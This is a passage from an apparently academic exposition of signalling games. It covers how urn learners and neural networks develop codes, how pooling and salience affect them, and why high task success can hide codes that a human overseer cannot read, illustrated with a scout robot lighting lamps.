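| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0 | 63 (90%) | 37 (80%) |

The success rate in the partial pooling column rises as the number of runs that reach a signalling system falls to zero. A designer who measured only task success would rate the pooled code in the last row highest, even though no pair there learned to tell all three states apart.

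### The same games with people

In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues tested these predictions on students. Each session had six senders and six receivers, and a computer paired them at random in every round. The states and signals were keyboard symbols such as @ and #, chosen because they have no natural order and no obvious associations with one another. After each round, both partners saw the state, the signal and the receiver's choice. The students played for money, and nobody told them how common each state was.

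With two equally common states, all four groups moved towards a signalling system, and most players were following it by round 30 of 60. When one state had a probability of 0.7, seven of eight groups reached or nearly reached a signalling system. In the other group, receivers always guessed the common state and senders chose their signals almost regardless of the state. At a probability of 0.9, four of eight groups failed to reach a signalling system. Only one of the four was a clear case of total pooling. In two others, receivers leaned towards the common state whatever the signal, and in the last, they kept following signals that carried little information.

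In the game with three equally common states, three of ten groups reached a signalling system, and none of the other seven settled into partial pooling. This is weak evidence that people avoid partial pooling, because ten groups would produce only about one case at the rate Barrett found for urn learners, and these groups were still improving when they stopped. Bruner and colleagues estimated the time needed by simulating groups of twelve urn learners, which took on average 6,789 rounds to come close to perfect signalling with two states and 43,993 with three. People learn far faster than urn learners, but 60 rounds may still be too few for three states.

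### Fewer signals than states

Agents have to pool states when they have fewer signals than states. If the scout had two lamps for its three states, no amount of learning could raise success above 2/3. In 200 runs of such a game, Barrett's pairs of urn learners always approached the maximum success rate.

People found it much harder to settle on a code when one signal had to stand for several states. In *How signaling conventions are established*, Cochran and Barrett (2020) ran the game with three states and two signals in twelve sessions, set up much like those of Bruner and colleagues. Only three sessions came close to the best possible code, and extending four of the sessions to 90 rounds didn't help. Cochran and Barrett argue that people keep a signal or act while it works and drop it after a few failures in a row. With only two signals for three states, even the best code fails in one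 round out of three, so players who react to failure keep abandoning good choices. All three successful groups had first played games with enough signals for every state and done well in them. They may have realised that some failures were unavoidable, though Cochran and Barrett allow that the link could be a coincidence.

When signals are scarce, agents also have to settle which states will share one. Suppose there are ten equally common states but only two signals. The receiver can have only one act for each signal at a time, so it can be right in at most two states out of ten, or 20% of rounds. It reaches 20% if the sender divides the states five and five, and also if one signal stands for a single state and the other for the remaining nine. But the even split carries 1 bit, while the one-and-nine split carries

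−(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) = 0.469 bits.

The codes succeed equally often, so the reward doesn't favor the more informative one. Yet LaCroix (2020), in *Communicative Bottlenecks Lead to Maximal Information Transfer*, found in simulations that learners tend towards it. Part of the reason is that there are far more ways to divide ten states evenly than to single one out. LaCroix concludes that this doesn't fully account for the results and leaves the rest unexplained.

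VanDrunen and Herrmann repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of urn learners and then changed only the payoffs, so that success in one of the ten states earned more than success in the others. The table shows how many pairs ended with each split. Its third column gives the number expected if each pair had picked at random from the 1,022 ways of dividing ten states between two signals.

| Split | Bits | Random choice | Equal rewards | One state pays double | One state pays ten times |
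|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1.000 | 247 | 232 | 64 | 1 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.971 | 411 | 524 | 441 | 11 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.881 | 235 | 205 | 381 | 146 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.722 | 88 | 38 | 100 | 476 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.469 | 20 | 1 | 14 | 363 |

With equal rewards, 756 pairs ended with one of the two most informative splits, compared with 658 under random choice. When the reward for one state was ten times as large, only 12 pairs did, while 839 ended with one of the two least informative splits and three learned no code. The counts are approximate because VanDrunen and Herrmann sorted pairs by the information their signals carried and assumed that a pair between two splits was moving toward the more informative one, but this rounding could not produce such a large reversal. They conclude that the preference for informative codes holds only on a "knife's-edge", when all rewards are equal.

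VanDrunen and Herrmann describe the codes that replace the informative ones as more successful in terms of reward, but reward alone can't explain the change. Suppose the valuable state is a gas leak. A one-and-nine code, which reserves one signal for the gas leak, lets the receiver act correctly in that state and one other, for an average reward of 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 per round. A five-and-five code earns the same if the receiver responds to one of the signals with the act for a gas leak. The change more likely arises during learning. Each success with the gas leak adds ten balls to the receiver's urn for the signal used, so the receiver soon responds to that signal almost only with the act for a gas leak. The sender's successes in other states then come mostly through the second signal, so the sender comes to use that signal for them.

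### What pooling costs an overseer

The label "fire or injured person" is correct for the pooled red lamp. An overseer who wants one word for each lamp will get a label that sounds more certain but is less accurate. In Barrett's pooled run, the receiver answered the shared signal with one of its two acts 62% of the time. If that act were bringing the extinguisher, someone watching the second robot might well label red "fire". That label would be wrong half the time, because half of all red lamps would still signal an injured person.

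A label that names only one of a signal's states does more harm when a rare state shares the signal with a common one. Suppose 80% of rooms are clear, 10% are on fire and 10% hold an injured person, and the scout lights green for both clear rooms and injured people. An overseer who reads green as "clear" is right eight times out of nine, and she would do well on a test with a random sample of messages. But every time she misreads green, she misses an injured person. An accurate label would be "clear eight times in nine, injured person one time in nine". It would need revising whenever the robots moved to a building with more casualties, even if the code stayed the same.

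A code that carries more information isn't always more useful to the person reading it. With the one-and-nine code, a lamp is reserved for gas leaks, so she knows exactly when there is one. Under the even split, the signal for a gas leak also covers four other states, so she can't be sure there is a leak. If she worries about the state that the reward favours, she is better off with the one-and-nine code, even though it carries less than half as much information. If she worries about one of the other nine states, she can't tell it apart from the eight others that share its signal in that code.

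The reward can also leave agents with no reason to separate two states she cares about. If an electrical fire and a burning wastebasket both call for the extinguisher, the robots lose no reward by using one lamp for both, even though only the electrical fire would make her cut the power. Barrett draws a similar lesson from simulations in which agents developed a simple grammar whose categories reflected whatever distinctions helped them succeed.

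A designer who keeps a record of the rooms can detect pooling by counting the states that prompted each signal, but only if the record distinguishes those states. If it lists both kinds of fire as "fire", the lamp they share will seem to have one clear meaning.

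## Salience in signalling games

If the robots' urns start out even, there is at most a one-in-six chance that the robots will settle on the lamp code the overseer can read. To improve those odds, a designer has to make that code stand out to the robots as well as to the overseer. In a related debate about language, philosophers have argued over whether something has to single out one of several equally good codes, or whether speakers can settle on one without such help.

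### How Lewis and Skyrms explain the choice

*Complex Signals* (LaCroix, 2020) describes three ways Lewis thought people could choose among equally good conventions. They can agree on one beforehand, pick the one that is salient, or "preeminently conspicuous" in Lewis's phrase, or follow precedent and repeat what worked before.

Quine's objection rules out agreement as the origin of a first language. Salience needs no words, but in Lewis's account it works through expectations. The scout would light red for a fire because red stands out as the colour of fire, and because it expects the second robot both to notice this and to expect the scout to notice it. Lewis thought that people rarely follow such a chain beyond the fourth step. VanDrunen and Herrmann note that he also thought an equilibrium's salience was only weak evidence that people would choose it.

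Skyrms's urn learners have no expectations, and at the start nothing distinguishes one lamp from another. He did not deny that many natural signals had a head start, but he studied what he called the "worst case scenario", in which signals have none, because a code that can emerge there should emerge more easily elsewhere. LaCroix gives another reason for leaving salience out: a model with salience built in explains less about how communication begins. This needn't worry a designer, who wants a particular code rather than an explanation of where codes come from.

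The two accounts nearly agree on precedent. Lewis described how people might coordinate by luck, remember it and do the same again, and Skyrms modelled this process mathematically with urns. They differ over whether anything needs to stand out before the first success.

VanDrunen and Herrmann therefore separate two kinds of salience. A signal gains *salience of precedent*, a term from Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden's 2003 reconstruction of Lewis, by having worked before. *Natural salience* is what a signal has before the agents use it to communicate. The two can favour different codes. If the robots' first lucky success pairs a fire with the green lamp, green has precedent for them, but red remains the natural choice for the bystander.

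### Amplifying precedent

*On Salience and Signalling in Sender-Receiver Games* (LaCroix, 2019) adds a parameter μ (mu), from 0 to 1, to the urn game to model cases between Lewis's and Skyrms's accounts. Each time an agent chooses, it takes its most reinforced option with probability μ and otherwise draws a ball at random. At μ = 0 the agents are ordinary urn learners, and as μ rises they follow precedent more closely.

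Suppose the scout's fire urn holds six red balls, three yellow and one green, and μ is 0.5. The chance that the scout lights red in a fire is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8,

compared with 0.6 in the ordinary game. The chance of yellow falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and that of green from 0.1 to 0.05.

LaCroix compares this rule to softmax, which makes an option's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of λ times its accumulated reward. With the same ten balls and λ = 0.5, softmax gives red 77%, yellow 17% and green 6%. The two rules diverge as balls accumulate. With 60, 30 and 10 balls, the shares are unchanged, so LaCroix's rule still gives red 80%. Softmax depends on the differences between the counts, which have grown, so it gives red almost 100%.

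Precedent matters most at the beginning. After one success with green for a fire, ordinary urn learners have a 42% chance of success in the next fire. At μ = 0.5, the chance is 65% if the robots break ties at random. The chance of success in each of the other two states falls slightly, from 31% to 26%, because the second robot is more likely to respond to green with the extinguisher. The average across all three states still rises from 34% to 39%.

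This also suggests why strong precedent reduces pooling. In the extreme case of μ = 1, again with random ties, once green has worked for a fire, the scout always lights green in a fire and the second robot always responds to green with the extinguisher. If the scout tries green for an injured person, it fails and neither urn changes. The scout therefore keeps trying lamps at random until it lights an unused one and the second robot happens to bring the stretcher. No lamp can come to stand for two states, because a lamp that already works for one state never succeeds in another. With three equally common states, the first lamp takes 3 rounds on average to gain a meaning, the second another 6.75 and the third another 27, so a complete code takes about 37 rounds on average.

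When μ is below 1, the protection is only partial, and it has to come early. If the scout's urn for an injured person already holds almost nothing but red balls, raising μ makes the scout even less likely to try yellow. Strong precedent is also risky when rewards are noisy, because a robot that always repeats its most successful choice may keep repeating one that was rewarded by mistake.

In LaCroix's simulations, agents with a higher μ avoided partial pooling more often and settled on a convention sooner. But the rule favours whatever happened to work first. LaCroix describes it as amplifying "accidentally evolved salience", which is as likely to favour green for fire as red, so the six lamp codes remain equally likely. Barrett's ordinary urn learners failed to reach a signalling system in 9.6% of three-state runs, which leaves each code about a 15% chance. Eliminating pooling would raise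 the readable code's chance only to about 17%.

A designer could still use the same mechanism by supplying the precedent. If she adds one red ball to the scout's fire urn before the first round, an ordinary urn learner lights red in a fire half the time. At μ = 0.5 it does so three times in four, and at μ = 1 it always does. When μ = 1, she needs to prepare only one of the robots. If the second robot starts with an extra ball in each urn for the act that is right under code 1, the scout can succeed only by using code 1.

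### Where natural salience comes from

Skyrms thought a signalling game could include natural salience simply by starting with unequal probabilities. VanDrunen and Herrmann wanted to explain how these unequal probabilities could arise. They distinguish positive natural salience, which comes from a prior association between a signal and what it stands for, from negative natural salience, which comes from an advantage in using a particular signal or code. The terms "positive" and "negative" do not mean that one kind is better than the other.

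Some caterpillars settle territorial disputes with vibrations made by their mandibles and rear segment. VanDrunen and Herrmann cite anatomical evidence that these displays developed from movements associated with violent defence of a territory. The vibrations had positive natural salience because an intruder that had encountered them during fights had reason to connect them with an owner before they became a signal of ownership.

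Their example of the negative kind comes from monkeys in Cameroon. On the savannah, the monkeys give a loud alarm call when they see dogs. In the forest, where dogs accompany human hunters, the monkeys use a quiet call that doesn't give away their position. The quiet call doesn't resemble a dog, but it is safer there.

Both kinds of salience depend on the agent. The overseer associates red with fire because she grew up among warning signs. Untrained robots have no such association, so red has no natural salience for them until a designer gives them suitable experience or rewards them more for using red.

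### Teaching the receiver first

In Model A, one of VanDrunen and Herrmann's simulations, the receiver learns to associate signals with acts before the sender begins to learn. The model has 16 states, 16 signals and 16 acts. The researchers choose one signalling system in advance. For an initial period, the sender does not play, and the receiver sees a cue in place of the sender's signal. With probability *p*, the cue is the signal that the chosen system assigns to the current state, and otherwise it is a random signal. The receiver learns from its successes by the usual urn rule. The sender then replaces the cue, starting with one ball of each kind in each of its urns, and the pair plays ten million more rounds.

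Barrett and Skyrms had already studied both kinds of game in *Self-assembling Games*. In a cue-reading game, the receiver learns to act on something in its surroundings that nobody sends. In a sensory-manipulation game, the sender learns to exploit responses that the receiver already has. Model A links the two games, because the receiver's habits from the first phase determine which signals bring the sender success in the second.

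VanDrunen and Herrmann measured how far the sender adopted the chosen code by counting the states for which its most likely signal matched the code. By chance, one state in 16 (6.25%) would match. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs for each setting.

| Practice rounds for the receiver | How often the cue is right | States with the chosen signal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no cue | 6.2% | 90.8% |
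| 100 | 100% | 11.6% | no higher than 90.8% |
| 500 | 100% | 53.6% | 92.6% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 97.8% | 99.3% |

The last row shows that even a weak cue can work if practice is long enough. With *p* = 0.2, and a random signal right one time in 16, the cue is right in 0.2 + 0.8/16 = 25% of rounds. Whichever cue the receiver sees, the matching state has a probability of 25% and each of the other fifteen has 5%, so the right act earns a reward five times as often as any other act. Over 10,000 rounds, the receiver sees each cue about 625 times, which is usually enough for that difference to show.

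A hundred rounds are too few even with a perfect cue. The receiver has to guess the act, and at first only one guess in 16 is right. It can therefore expect about seven successes, spread over 16 urns, which leaves most of the urns almost as even as before. With 1,000 rounds and a perfect cue, the later success rate reached 98.4%. VanDrunen and Herrmann conclude that the length of practice matters more than the strength of the cue.

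Practice with a completely random cue slightly lowered later success, from 90.8% without practice to 90.2% after 5,000 practice rounds and 90.4% after 10,000. This may be because the receiver had strengthened accidental habits that the sender then had to work around.

These results suggest a way for a designer to seed a readable code. She could let the second robot practise in rooms where the lamps already follow code 1 before the scout starts learning. Nobody would need to tell the scout which code to use, since it would succeed by using code 1, which its partner had already learned. VanDrunen and Herrmann compared the sender's signals with a randomly chosen code and had no human read them. But if the designer had chosen a code that an overseer already knew, a score of 97.8% would mean that the sender's usual signal matched that code for nearly all 16 states.

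The noise in Model A was also unusually harmless because it spread errors evenly over all 16 signals, so the correct signal always had an advantage over the others. If a person labelling the practice rooms kept confusing an electrical fire with a burning wastebasket, more practice would strengthen the confusion. The method also gives no head start to states the designer did not anticipate.

### Paying more for the readable code

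A designer who can't give the receiver practice might instead add a bonus for readable signals. Model B tests a version of this, again with 16 states. A success earns *r* if the pair uses the signal that a chosen code assigns to the state, and 1 otherwise. The bonus applies to each state separately, so a pair can earn it in some states while using other signals for the rest.

Skyrms's results gave some reason to expect that this would also reduce pooling. He had found that urn learners are less likely to pool when their urns start with less weight, which makes each reward count for more. Larger rewards have a similar effect. In Model B, a bonus of ten times the normal reward raised the success rate from 90.8% to 95.3%, and the share of states for which senders used the chosen signal from 6.2% to 47.6%.

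Much larger bonuses had almost no further effect. When the payoff for the chosen signals was 1,000 times that for the others, senders used them for 48.1% of states, and the success rate was 95.9%.

The likely reason is that a robot can't learn from a bonus it has never received. With untouched urns, each of the 16 signals is equally likely to bring a first success, and only one carries the bonus. On average, a state would therefore have about 15 ordinary successes before its first with a bonus. Each ordinary success adds a ball to an urn that began with 16, so some states settle on other signals before the bonus arrives. Multiplying the bonus by a hundred strengthens its effect once received but doesn't make it arrive sooner.

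A code that matches an overseer's phrasebook in about half the states may be more dangerous for her than a completely unfamiliar one. If she checks the first few signals and they mean what she expects, she has reason to trust the others. She can't detect her mistake from the pair's high success rate, because the robots do equally well with signals she misreads. A designer who relies on a bonus therefore has to test each signal, or find a way to make the robots try the favoured signals early, while their urns are still nearly even.

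### Learning where to look

The models described so far all assume that the receiver knows which feature of the sender's behaviour carries the signal. *Sifting the Signal from the Noise* (Herrmann and VanDrunen, 2022) drops this assumption. Someone who waves a red flag might be signalling with its colour, with the pattern of the waving or with the place where she stands, and a newcomer has to find out which. *Self-Assembling Games and the Evolution of Salience* (Barrett, 2023) models the same process, in which agents come to attend to the sources of information that have led them to act successfully.

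In Herrmann and VanDrunen's *attention game*, the receiver has an extra urn that determines what it looks at. The second robot might first draw a ball marked "lamp" or "wheels". If it draws "lamp", it draws an act from the urn for the lamp's colour, and if it draws "wheels", from the urn for the direction the scout's wheels point. After a success, it adds a ball to each urn it drew from. The robot can therefore learn to watch the lamp while it and the scout are still working out what the colours mean.

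This works when the other features are unrelated to the signal. When they are correlated with it, Herrmann and VanDrunen found a trade-off between learning which feature is the signal and acting successfully. Suppose the scout usually turns its wheels left when it lights red. A second robot that watches the wheels will often do the right thing, so it is less likely to switch to watching the lamp. If it keeps watching the wheels, an overseer who knows exactly what each lamp colour means will be reading a signal that the second robot ignores.

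### A cue that is too good

In Model A, the helpful cue disappeared when the sender began. In VanDrunen and Herrmann's Model A/1, the cue remains, and the sender chooses which of two channels to control while the receiver chooses which to watch. The plain channel shows a random signal if the sender leaves it alone. The other channel, if left alone, shows the same kind of cue as in Model A, matching the state with probability *p* and showing a random signal otherwise. There is no practice period, and each run lasts ten million rounds.

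Suppose every door in the damaged building has a status light, which works as a cue with *p* = 0.6. With three states, the light is right in 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 73% of rooms. The scout can override the door light or signal with its own lamp. The second robot can watch either one. Suppose it already watches the door light and knows what the colours mean.

If the scout overrides the door light before it has learned a code, it replaces a useful cue with a random colour, and success falls from 73% to 33%. If it uses its own lamp, success stays at 73%, because the second robot isn't looking at the lamp. The scout therefore learns to leave the door light alone, and the pair stays at 73%, although a signalling system on either channel would raise success to 100%.

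The same thing happened in the simulations. As the cue became more reliable, receivers became more likely to watch it. Senders became slightly more likely to use that channel while the cue was weak, then much less likely as it became strong. The average success rate fell until *p* reached about 0.6 or 0.7, then climbed above its starting level as the cue became nearly perfect. These effects were larger in games with more states.

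With a perfect cue, the receiver needs no help, so the sender can only lower the success rate by interfering. Pairs that communicated through the cue's channel did worse on average than the rest. At *p* = 0.9 with 16 states, the cue alone allows a success rate of 0.9 + 0.1/16 = 90.6%, almost the same as the 90.8% that pairs reach in the ordinary signalling game. But even a weak cue is better than a beginner's random signals, so the sender's first attempts lower the success rate whenever *p* is above zero.

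VanDrunen and Herrmann take this as a correction to Skyrms, who wrote that natural salience would make the growth of a signalling system "that much easier". Their results support him once both agents are using the same channel. Among pairs that both used the cue's channel, a moderate cue made senders more likely to adopt the code that the cue suggested. With 16 states, this effect was strongest at *p* = 0.4. But a strong cue made the agents less likely to end up using the same channel.

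High task success can therefore hide the fact that the robots aren't communicating, and their lamps may make this even harder to notice. The second robot succeeds by watching the door light, but after each success the scout still adds a ball for the lamp colour it used. The scout gradually forms habits, such as lighting yellow in most fires, that don't influence its partner. An analyst who measured only the link between lamps and rooms would find that the signals carry information about the rooms. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, the scout would show positive signalling without positive listening by the second robot.

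### When the sender can't silence the cue

In Model A/1, the sender can replace the cue completely, which is often unrealistic. Charles Darwin imagined that language might have begun when an unusually wise ape imitated a predator's growl to warn its companions. The ape could growl when the predator was silent, but its companions would still hear any growls the predator made.

In Model A/2, the sender can no longer erase the predator's sound. A predator is present half the time and, when present, makes its sound with probability *p*. The sender can imitate that sound, make a different one or keep quiet, and the receiver listens for one of the two sounds. VanDrunen and Herrmann had expected this limit to stop success and communication from diverging.

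They report that the pattern remained but did little harm in this model. The success rate was 99.6% when the predator was always silent, fell to a low of 97.8% at *p* = 0.4, and was 99.8% when the predator always made its sound. A few pairs that failed to coordinate brought the average down. At *p* = 0.4, only 0.3% of pairs had a success rate of 75% or less. Senders used the predator's sound to warn of it 40% of the time when the predator was silent. This rose to 61% at *p* = 0.7, then fell as the predator's own sound became reliable enough to make the warning unnecessary.

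VanDrunen and Herrmann suggest that this may help explain why so few human words imitate what they stand for. If strong natural salience often prevents a signal from developing, most of the conventions we observe should have started with little or none of it. They add that a full argument would require knowing how common strong natural salience was initially.

### Withdrawing the cue

A perfect cue helped the receiver prepare for communication in Model A but made communication unnecessary in Model A/1, probably because Model A removed the cue before the sender started to signal. For the two robots, this suggests that the designer should let the second robot learn from the door lights, then switch them off or hide them from it before the scout starts to signal. The second robot would still respond to red with the extinguisher, but only the scout could now show it a red light. The two models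 also differ in other ways, such as whether the agents choose a channel, so a simulation that changed only when the cue is removed would be a better test.

The designer often can't remove every cue. The second robot may need its own smoke sensor to move around safely. The scout then has little to gain by reporting fires its partner can already detect, and their code may cover only what the sensor misses. An overseer who reads the lamps but can't see the sensor's readings would get an incomplete account of the building, even if she understood every signal.

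The danger is probably greater in Model A/1 than for robots that can use several sources at once. The model's receiver watches only one channel in each round, so it has to give up the cue to read a message. VanDrunen and Herrmann note that a receiver that can watch several channels might still find the sender's signal useful. If the second robot could see both the door light and the scout's lamp, it could keep using the door light while the scout experimented with the lamp, and it could learn to rely on the lamp in the rooms where the door light was wrong.

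## What changes when the learners are neural networks

In VanDrunen and Herrmann's simulations, a designer could choose a code in advance and senders would adopt it for nearly all of the 16 states. But the learners were urns, and the agents people will need to oversee are neural networks. The urn model makes it easy to give a code a head start because of four assumptions, all of which can fail in neural networks. Each state has its own urn, so learning about one state doesn't affect what is learned about the others. The modeller writes the list of states. Signals have no parts in common. The two robots learn independently, each from its own successes.

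### Urns and networks in the same game

*Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts, 2020) tests urn learners and neural networks on the same task. The states in the game come in opposite pairs, like danger and safety, and there are too few symbols to give each state its own. With eight states, the agents have five symbols and must agree on one to mean "the opposite of". Agents that never use negation can succeed in at most half the rounds.

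The table shows the highest success rate the agents reached, averaged over ten runs. Every agent played both sender and receiver.

| States | Agents in the population | Urn learners | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 93.1% | 84.9% |
| 8 | 5 | 93.5% | 87.2% |
| 16 | 2 | 87.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 5 | 83.5% | 76.2% |

All the averages are well above 50%, so both kinds of learner can find a code with a simple rule in it. The urns' lead is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals are clearly separate only for two agents with 16 states, and the researchers chose the networks' settings by rule of thumb. The game also helped both kinds of learner by supplying the opposite of each state, so they only had to find a word for the operation.

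The urn learners also had the advantage of regular resets, which gave neglected options a new chance. At each reset, Todd and colleagues shrank every urn to about 100 balls in the same proportions, then added one ball of every kind. In Barrett's pooled run, the two robots had one chance in 19 billion of succeeding with yellow for an injured person. After such a reset, each of the two balls they needed would be one of about 103 in its urn, so the chance of drawing both would be about one in 10,600.

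A few neural runs got stuck at a success rate of around 30%. Todd and colleagues suspect partial pooling but did not check the codes.

### One network for every state

An urn learner can't apply what it learns about fires to other states. A network uses the same weights for every state, so an adjustment made after a fire can change how it responds to all of them. This allows networks to send messages about things they have never encountered.

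Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, trained networks on 363 of 463 everyday concepts, such as cats and sofas, each represented by a list of attributes such as having a tail or wheels. The sender described one concept and the receiver had to pick it out of five. The researchers then tested the networks on the other 100 concepts, for which an urn learner would have had no urns. With messages of up to ten symbols, receivers were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

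This ability makes the messages harder for an overseer to interpret. About 98% of the sender's messages about the new concepts had not appeared in training. A phrasebook compiled from the training messages would contain few of them, so she could read the rest only if she understood how a message's parts contributed to its meaning.

Shared weights also change what a head start does. If a designer teaches the scout to light red for kitchen fires, it may light red for office fires without further training, which would help her with states she can't list. But it may also light red for a sunset seen through a window. Later training on clear rooms can also undo what a network learned about fires, whereas an extra red ball in the fire urn stays there whatever happens in clear rooms. VanDrunen and Herrmann's results can't show how these effects would balance out, because none of them occurs in urns.

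### Pooling when signals are plentiful

The networks in Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment also pooled. When messages could have at most two symbols, senders used only 31 different messages for the 363 training concepts, an average of nearly 12 concepts per message. They did this even though their alphabet of 100 symbols allowed 10,000 two-symbol messages.

Receivers were still right 92.0% of the time, because they had only five candidates to choose from. If 31 messages divide 363 concepts evenly, a wrong candidate picked at random has about a 3% chance of sharing the target's message. A receiver guessing at random among the candidates that fit the message would be right 94% of the time. A separate message for every concept would raise success by only about six points, so training puts little pressure on the networks to abandon the pooled code.

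Lazaridou and colleagues identify this with the partial pooling seen in signalling games, and suggest that networks develop it because pooled codes are numerous, fairly successful and hard to leave. Skyrms had proposed letting agents invent new signals, so the researchers allowed longer messages. With up to five symbols per message, senders used 293 messages and success rose to 98.2%. Allowing up to ten raised these figures to 355 and 98.5%.

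This resembles Barrett's finding that spare signals prevent pooling, but the cause is probably different. Barrett's stuck learners had no spare signals, whereas these senders had thousands of unused symbol pairs. Longer messages may have given the sender's early, random attempts more ways to differ from one another.

The choice of wrong candidates affected which concepts shared a message. When the researchers drew these candidates at random, concepts with the same message tended to be alike. They then drew candidates that often appear together in captioned photographs, so a goat was more likely to appear beside a sheep than beside a bicycle. The networks now had to tell similar animals apart, and concepts that shared a message had less in common. A designer can therefore get agents to separate two states by often showing them together in training. However, the messages that still cover several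 states may then group dissimilar ones, which makes those messages hard to label.

### Paying agents to signal and to listen

Networks can also fall into total pooling. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) tries to prevent this by turning Lowe and colleagues' two measures, positive signalling and positive listening, into training incentives.

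The signalling incentive rewards a sender for varying its messages across situations while keeping them fairly predictable within each one. The listening incentive rewards a receiver according to how much its behaviour after a message differs from an estimate of what it would have done without one. Each incentive gives the other agent a reason to learn. The second robot can gain by watching the scout's lamps once they vary with the room, and the scout can gain by choosing its lamps well once the second robot responds to them.

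In the first test, each agent saw a handwritten digit and the receiver had to give the sum of the two. Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents in each condition. With neither incentive, no pair did appreciably better than the 10% accuracy possible without communication. The share of pairs that learned to communicate usefully was 88% with the listening incentive, 98% with the signalling incentive and 100% with both.

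The second test, Treasure Hunt, had a "finder" that could see treasure in one of four tunnels but couldn't reach it, and a "collector" that could reach it but had to search. In 50 runs without communication, the highest final reward was 13. The share of runs that beat this was 28% when the agents could communicate but had no incentives, 84% with the signalling incentive, 64% with the listening incentive and 94% with both. But Eccles and colleagues found that pairs often settled on a poor code in which the finder reported on only one tunnel.

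In a typical run with both incentives, one symbol correctly indicated that the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. The collector also acted on that symbol. When the researchers replaced the finder's messages with a constant stream of it, the collector reached the tunnel in 36 steps on average, instead of 101. In the run with the highest reward, the finder seemed to report on several tunnels, but the best indicator of any one tunnel was right only 56% of the time. The more successful code was harder to read one symbol at a time, perhaps because its meaning depended on several messages in a row.

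These incentives reward informative codes, whether or not a person can read them. A signalling bonus would reward code 6, which the bystander can't read, as much as code 1. It can also reward information that nobody needs, so a scout that lit its lamps according to the colour of the wallpaper would earn the full bonus. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) applies the signalling incentive to messages made of decimal numbers, where it likewise doesn't favour any particular code.

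### States that nobody listed

In an urn model, the modeller includes an urn for fires after listing "fire" as a state. A neural network receives numbers from a camera and has to find its own distinctions, which may differ from the designer's.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found a case of this when they repeated an image game from 2017. Both networks saw two photographs of different kinds of thing, and the sender sent the receiver one of 100 symbols to indicate the target. A vision network trained to recognise objects had already processed the photographs, so information about what they showed was available. The networks learned to play perfectly. When the researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise, the receiver still found the target 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

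In a harder version, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, such as a different beaver. This should have forced the networks to communicate about beavers rather than details of one picture. Yet networks trained this way were right 87% of the time on noise, slightly more often than on the photographs they had trained for.

The networks' success on noise shows that they could manage without recognising any objects. It doesn't prove that they ignored the objects in real photographs, so Bouchacourt and Baroni also examined how each network represented the images internally. They measured the similarity between every pair of images in the sender's representations and in the receiver's, then correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.98, so the two networks represented the images in almost the same way. But the scores from either network had a correlation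 of only 0.33 with those from the original input. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender's representations, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target within a pair of noise images, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. They infer that the sender was comparing the two images. A symbol might then mean something like "the brighter one" rather than describe a property of a single image, and an overseer who saw only the target could not work that out.

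### Making low-level details useless

The networks could rely on fine visual detail because both saw the same image. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) removed this shortcut by randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring each photograph during training, differently for each network. They used 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The sender could send only one of 2,048 symbols at a time, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 images, so random guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time.

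The table compares training with identical and altered photographs. Its last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the symbols followed the human categories.

| Photographs in training | Vision network | Success on new photographs | Success on noise | Link with human categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Identical | shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | no better than chance |
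| Altered | separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Altered | shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

The pair with the highest task success used a code with no detectable link to human categories. Altering the photographs lowered task success by about ten points but reduced performance on noise to chance. This gave the advantage to codes based on what the photographs showed, and the designer didn't have to name any categories or change the reward.

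Many of the resulting symbols stood for things a person could recognise, though English didn't always have a word for them. One covered birds on branches, another dogs indoors and another objects that glow in the dark. An overseer could learn such meanings from examples, but she would have many to learn because the sender used 2,042 symbols. Dessì and colleagues call the code "partially interpretable" and say its usefulness to people working with the agents still needs testing.

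Later work gives clearer evidence of the problem than of the remedy. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024) repeated the image game with a newer vision network. The agents' representations again grew more like each other and less like the input, and the agents again succeeded on noise. The researchers tried to stop this drift by adding a training penalty that grew when the sender's and receiver's representations of the images differed from each other, or when either agent's differed from the vision network's.

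The penalty kept the representations close to the input, but the agents did no better on photographs and still did better than chance on noise. It also didn't help them with pairs such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree, where only the relation between the objects differs.

This suggests that making agents see more as people do isn't enough to make their code readable. The penalty controls how the agents represent an image, but not which part of that representation they put into a message. Dessì and colleagues' method instead caused messages about low-level details to fail. The two experiments also differed in their data and in how the networks learned to see, so a fair comparison would need to test both methods in the same game.

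Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found a problem with topographic similarity, the usual measure of compositional structure. In ordinary training, it had a correlation of 0.84 with the similarity between the two agents' representations. A high score may therefore reflect how similarly the agents represent images, whether or not a person could break their messages into meaningful parts.

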